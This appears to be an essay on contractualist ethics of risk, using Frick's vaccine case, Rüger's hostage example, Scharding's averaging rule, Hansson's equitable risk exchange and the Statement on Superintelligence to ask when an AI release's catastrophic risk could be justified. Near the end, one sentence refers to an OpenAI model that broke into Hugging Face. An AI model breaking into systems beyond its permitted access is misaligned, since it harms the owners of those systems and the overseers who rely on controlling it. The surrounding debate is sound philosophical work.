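Since nobody can obtain everyone's actual consent, one might ask what people would agree to if they were well informed and reasonable. Doctors ask a similar question when they treat an unconscious patient. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, which is a fair reply to the claim that people are bound by a promise they never made.

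Contractualism, the moral theory of T. M. Scanlon, uses hypothetical agreement differently. Rüger (2018) explains in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* that, under this theory, an action is right if it follows a principle that no individual could reasonably reject for personal reasons. The agreement is a way of checking those reasons, so nobody has to have actually agreed. Contractualists compare individual complaints one by one instead of adding them up, so they would save one person from a fatal illness before sparing any number of people a headache.

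Aaron James's *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) sets out a dilemma that risk creates for contractualism. If the people who end up as victims can object on the basis of what happened to them, the risks of most public policy become hard to justify. But it is unclear how contractualism differs from cost-benefit analysis if only expected outcomes count. James and the philosopher Johann Frick defend a version in which a risk is permissible if one can justify it to each person given their prospects beforehand.

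Frick's main example concerns a virus that will kill a million children unless they receive one of three vaccines.

| Vaccine | What happens | Strongest complaint beforehand | Strongest complaint afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every child survives with one paralysed leg | A paralysed leg | A paralysed leg |
| 2 | Each child has an independent 0.1% risk of death and is otherwise unharmed | A 0.1% risk of death | Death |
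| 3 | A known group of 1,000 children die and the rest are unharmed | Certain death | Death |

Vaccine 2 gives the children the best prospects and vaccine 3 the worst. But vaccine 1 is the best if we judge by the complaints of the eventual victims, because vaccine 2 will almost certainly fail at least one of the million children.

Frick considers a single child, Ann. If full health is worth 10 to her, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, vaccine 1 gives her 8 and vaccine 2 gives her an expected 9.99. Anyone who cared only about Ann would choose vaccine 2, and the same is true of every other child. Whatever happens, we can tell each child that we did what was best for them when we had to choose.

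This is the unanimity principle applied to people's interests instead of their preferences. Using interests avoids spurious unanimity, because whoever decides can use one set of probabilities for everybody, but it also means that the calculation ignores each person's attitude to risk. In the four-party example, a release with a 3% risk raises everyone's expected living standard to 194.3. If living standards measured well-being, a developer could tell the public that the release was in its interest, even though the public values the release no more than a guaranteed living standard of 55.5.

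### Known and unknown victims

Rüger thinks contractualists should reject the argument about Ann, though he finds it seductive. He imagines a villain who has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, 25 of them made of extra-heavy glass. You must choose whether he shoots at the ordinary box, killing the hostage inside, or at the other 25, leaving each of those hostages with slight but permanent injuries and a well-being of 9.5 instead of 10. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, then under contractualism you should save her, because no other hostage has a complaint nearly as strong as hers.

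Now suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in which. If the villain shoots at the ordinary box, each hostage has an expected well-being of 25/26 × 10 = 9.62. If he shoots at the others, it is (25 × 9.5 + 10) / 26 = 9.52. Frick's view now requires you to let one hostage die to spare 25 people minor injuries. Rüger holds that making the boxes opaque changes nothing that matters morally. He argues that Frick's view implicitly adds up the small harms, which contractualists are supposed to refuse to do.

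The objection applies to safety testing. If a test would show that a release endangers the patients of one particular hospital, a developer that skipped it would turn identified victims into unidentified ones, and the strongest complaint anyone could make before the release would be weaker. Frick partly answers this, because he excuses such ignorance only when finding out would cost more than we can reasonably expect anyone to spend. A developer therefore couldn't use ignorance as an excuse after skipping a cheap test, but it still could if the test were too expensive.

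*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* would avoid Rüger's result by discounting complaints only for objective risk, since the person in the ordinary box was in danger all along. Rüger replies that it makes no moral difference whether a risk is objective or reflects our ignorance, and he doubts that objective probabilities exist.

### Complaints after the harm

*The Luckless and the Doomed* defends the other side of the dilemma, on which actual victims' complaints count in full. It concedes that this view seems to prohibit many valuable activities that most people consider permissible, and considers how best to respond.

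The view also has trouble with shared catastrophes. If the 1,000 people who each face a 1% risk of death face it independently, at least one of them will almost certainly die, but if they share a single risk, probably none will. A contractualist who objects to vaccine 2 because a victim is practically certain should object much more to the independent risks than to the shared risk that could kill all 1,000. She could avoid this by giving full weight to every complaint that might arise, however unlikely, but then she would also have to forbid driving.

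According to *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, another weakness of looking only at prospects is that it cannot explain why we should compensate people harmed by a beneficial but risky activity. Suppose an activity gives each of 1,000 people $100 but costs one of them, at random, $20,000. Each person's expected gain is $80. If they each paid $20 into a fund for the victim, everyone would gain exactly $80. The expected gain is the same with or without the fund, so a theory that considers only expected gains gives no reason to require it, but most people would think the victim deserves the money.

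Even a clear duty to compensate can fail in practice if nobody can identify the victims. Hansson describes three chemicals, each of which gives cancer to five of the 1,000 people exposed to it. The first causes a cancer that hardly anyone gets otherwise, so doctors can identify all five victims. The second raises the number of leukaemia cases from 10 to 15, and nobody can tell which five it caused. The third raises the number of lung cancers from 100 to 105, a change too small to distinguish from chance. An AI system that slightly worsened medical decisions across a country might harm thousands of people, none of whom could prove it. A rule that permitted risks only with guaranteed compensation would also rule out any risk of extinction, because nobody could honour the guarantee.

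Lenman (2008), in *Contractualism and risk imposition*, explores an alternative that does not rely on prospects alone. Under his Aim Consistency Principle, the assessment of an action depends on which aims it is in principle consistent with, whatever the person actually intends. Driving carefully is consistent with the aim that no pedestrian comes to harm, but running somebody over to reach a hospital sooner is not.

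For a release, the test would be whether a developer that aimed to protect everyone could have acted the same way. A developer that ignored a known flaw to meet a launch date would fail. This is a good test of whether a developer took enough care. It helps much less with the danger that remains after every reasonable precaution, so we cannot use it to judge whether 3% is too high.

### Scharding's average and the cautious minority

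The philosopher Tobey Scharding brings people's own attitudes to risk back into contractualism by permitting only risks below the population's average risk preference. Everyone's caution therefore affects the limit, but no single person can block a release.

The limit depends on what one averages. In the society of 10,000 people described earlier, the average acceptance threshold is 3.5%. Averaging the coefficient θ instead, and then calculating the threshold of a person with that average, gives a limit of 1.8%. Both figures are well above the 0.75% that the 6,000 members of the public would accept, so either method overrides a cautious majority here. Thresholds cannot fall below zero but can rise to 100%, which gives bold people more influence on the average. The investors make up less than 2% of the population but contribute 29% of the 3.5% average.

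A cautious minority fares worse still. Suppose 90 people would accept a 5% risk and ten would accept only 0.1%. The average is 4.51%, so applying Scharding's rule to thresholds would permit a release with a 4% risk, 40 times what the ten would accept. If the ten refused any risk at all, the limit would fall only to 4.5%.

Contractualists promise a justification that each person could accept given what she stands to lose, and the ten stand to lose their lives in a gamble they consider reckless. Telling them that their views counted as much as anyone else's is a reasonable defence of a voting procedure, but it falls short of that promise. The rule would be easier to defend if the developer first did what it could to bring the risk closer to the minority's limit, and used the average only for whatever risk remained.

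### Fair exchanges of risk

In Sven Ove Hansson's theory of acceptable risk, everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others. Society may override this right if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. In road traffic, for example, drivers endanger each other, but each of them gets to travel, and most would be worse off if nobody could drive.

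An AI release fits this model less well. Members of the public do not release dangerous systems of their own, so they impose no matching risk on the developer and can only receive a share of the benefits. Whether the exchange is to their advantage depends heavily on the size of that share. If success raised their living standard from 100 to 101 instead of 200, the public's threshold would fall from 0.75% to 0.02%.

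For Hansson, the system must be equitable as well as advantageous. If the risk were 0.01% and success raised the public to 101 and the investors to 1,000, both groups would gain by their own standards, but the public could still object that it bore the same danger as the investors for a tiny part of the reward. This objection seems right for many possible releases, and a unanimous vote would not reveal it.

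His condition applies to a whole system of risks, so it doesn't require every release to benefit everyone. A person who loses from one release may gain from the next. This is sensible for small harms, but not for a catastrophe that prevents any later release from making up for the loss.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025, a campaign organised by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, applied the idea of public consent to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, signatories of the campaign's Statement on Superintelligence want a ban on developing such AI. The ban would stay in place until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly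 supports going ahead.

The call to ban AI superintelligence has unusually varied supporters. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* adds Yoshua Bengio, who, like Hinton, has won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and politicians from the left and the right. But the signatories are self-selected, and 50,000 people are about one in 160,000 worldwide.

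The organisers also commissioned a poll. Zvi reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that 64% agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo. According to a fuller account in a comment on plex's forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), the 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, and the 5% supported fast, unregulated development. This is good evidence that few people like the present arrangement. It does not show how much risk they would accept, because respondents could have taken "safe" to mean anything from no risk to a risk similar to that of flying.

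The two conditions sensibly leave scientists to settle how dangerous the technology is and the public to settle whether to accept the danger. The statement also places the burden of proof on people who claim that superintelligence is safe. In science, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the burden normally falls on whoever claims that an effect exists, so a suspected danger counts for little until somebody proves it. But the signatories want superintelligence treated the way an airline should treat an engine it suspects of a serious defect. The airline should delay the flight without waiting for proof, because a needless delay does far less harm than a crash.

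Opponents can fairly object that both conditions are vague. The statement does not specify how much support is needed, whose support counts or who decides when the conditions have been met. Scientists might agree that the risk is 1% and still disagree about whether 1% is safe. Experts also differ widely on catastrophic risks, as the survey by Saeri and colleagues showed, so widely that a consensus might take decades, which would make a temporary prohibition practically permanent.

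The statement gets one aspect of the timing right by asking for agreement before development. OpenAI had not released the model that broke into Hugging Face, so a public vote on its release would have come too late to prevent that attack.

### What an assembly could decide

A citizens' assembly would give a better idea of public support than signatures or a short poll. The organisers choose members of the public by lot, give them time to question experts and then ask them to vote. The members could therefore meet the condition of being informed, which is unrealistic for eight billion people.

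But selecting an assembly by lot does not authorize its members to act for everyone else. In an assembly of 100, a minority that makes up 2% of the population has a 13% chance of having no members. Any members it does have can speak only for themselves, since nobody elected them. An assembly's approval is best understood as evidence of what people would accept after careful thought, which makes it a form of hypothetical consent.

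An assembly's decision would bind a developer only if the developer had promised in advance to follow it or a law required it to. Otherwise, the vote would be advisory. Even a binding vote in one country would leave out people elsewhere who would face the same catastrophe. An international assembly would solve that problem only if governments agreed to enforce its decisions.

### The cost of requiring consent

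A general requirement of consent would stop far more than dangerous AI. For example, any resident of a town could veto its power station. Robert Nozick, who based his political philosophy on individual rights, asked how small a probability of harm can be and still violate someone's rights. If any probability is enough, almost everything people do is wrong, but if only larger ones count, somebody has to choose the threshold.

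Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, makes the same point against contractualists. She argues that many of their principles are really forms of aggregation, and that the rest work only in unusual cases and would rule out all action if applied to ordinary activities that impose some risk on others. Waisman, in *Reasonable Precaution for the Individual*, explains that negligence law treats imposing risks on others as an acceptable and unavoidable part of social life, provided people take reasonable precautions, although there is no consensus on what those are.

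This argument is convincing against demanding everyone's consent to every risk, but weaker against demanding broad consent to a few. The risks of power stations and skyscrapers are mostly local, insurers can cover many of the losses, and society can learn from a failure and build the next one better. None of this holds for a catastrophe that strikes everyone, so a government could require public approval for releases that might cause one and leave ordinary products to negligence law.

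Delay would still harm people, and those it harms have not consented to it either. Take a patient who will die this year unless the new system finds a cure. If the release has a probability p of killing everyone and otherwise saves her, she can claim a 1 − p chance of life. Nobody else can claim more than protection from a probability p of death. If lives count equally and contractualists must satisfy the strongest individual claim based on prospects, hers wins as long as

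1 − p > p,

which means at any risk below 50%. One patient could therefore justify a 49% chance of killing eight billion people, because contractualists do not add up the claims against her.

Few contractualists would accept that conclusion, and they have a plausible way to resist it. The disease already threatens the patient, whereas the release would create a new danger for everyone else. People normally need permission to endanger others, but they don't need permission to decline a dangerous way of helping. Someone waiting for a new drug may not test it by putting it in the city's water supply, even if they will certainly die without it. The patient's situation does give society a strong reason to finish the safety work quickly, and to offer her the system earlier if engineers can confine its risks to people who choose to take them.
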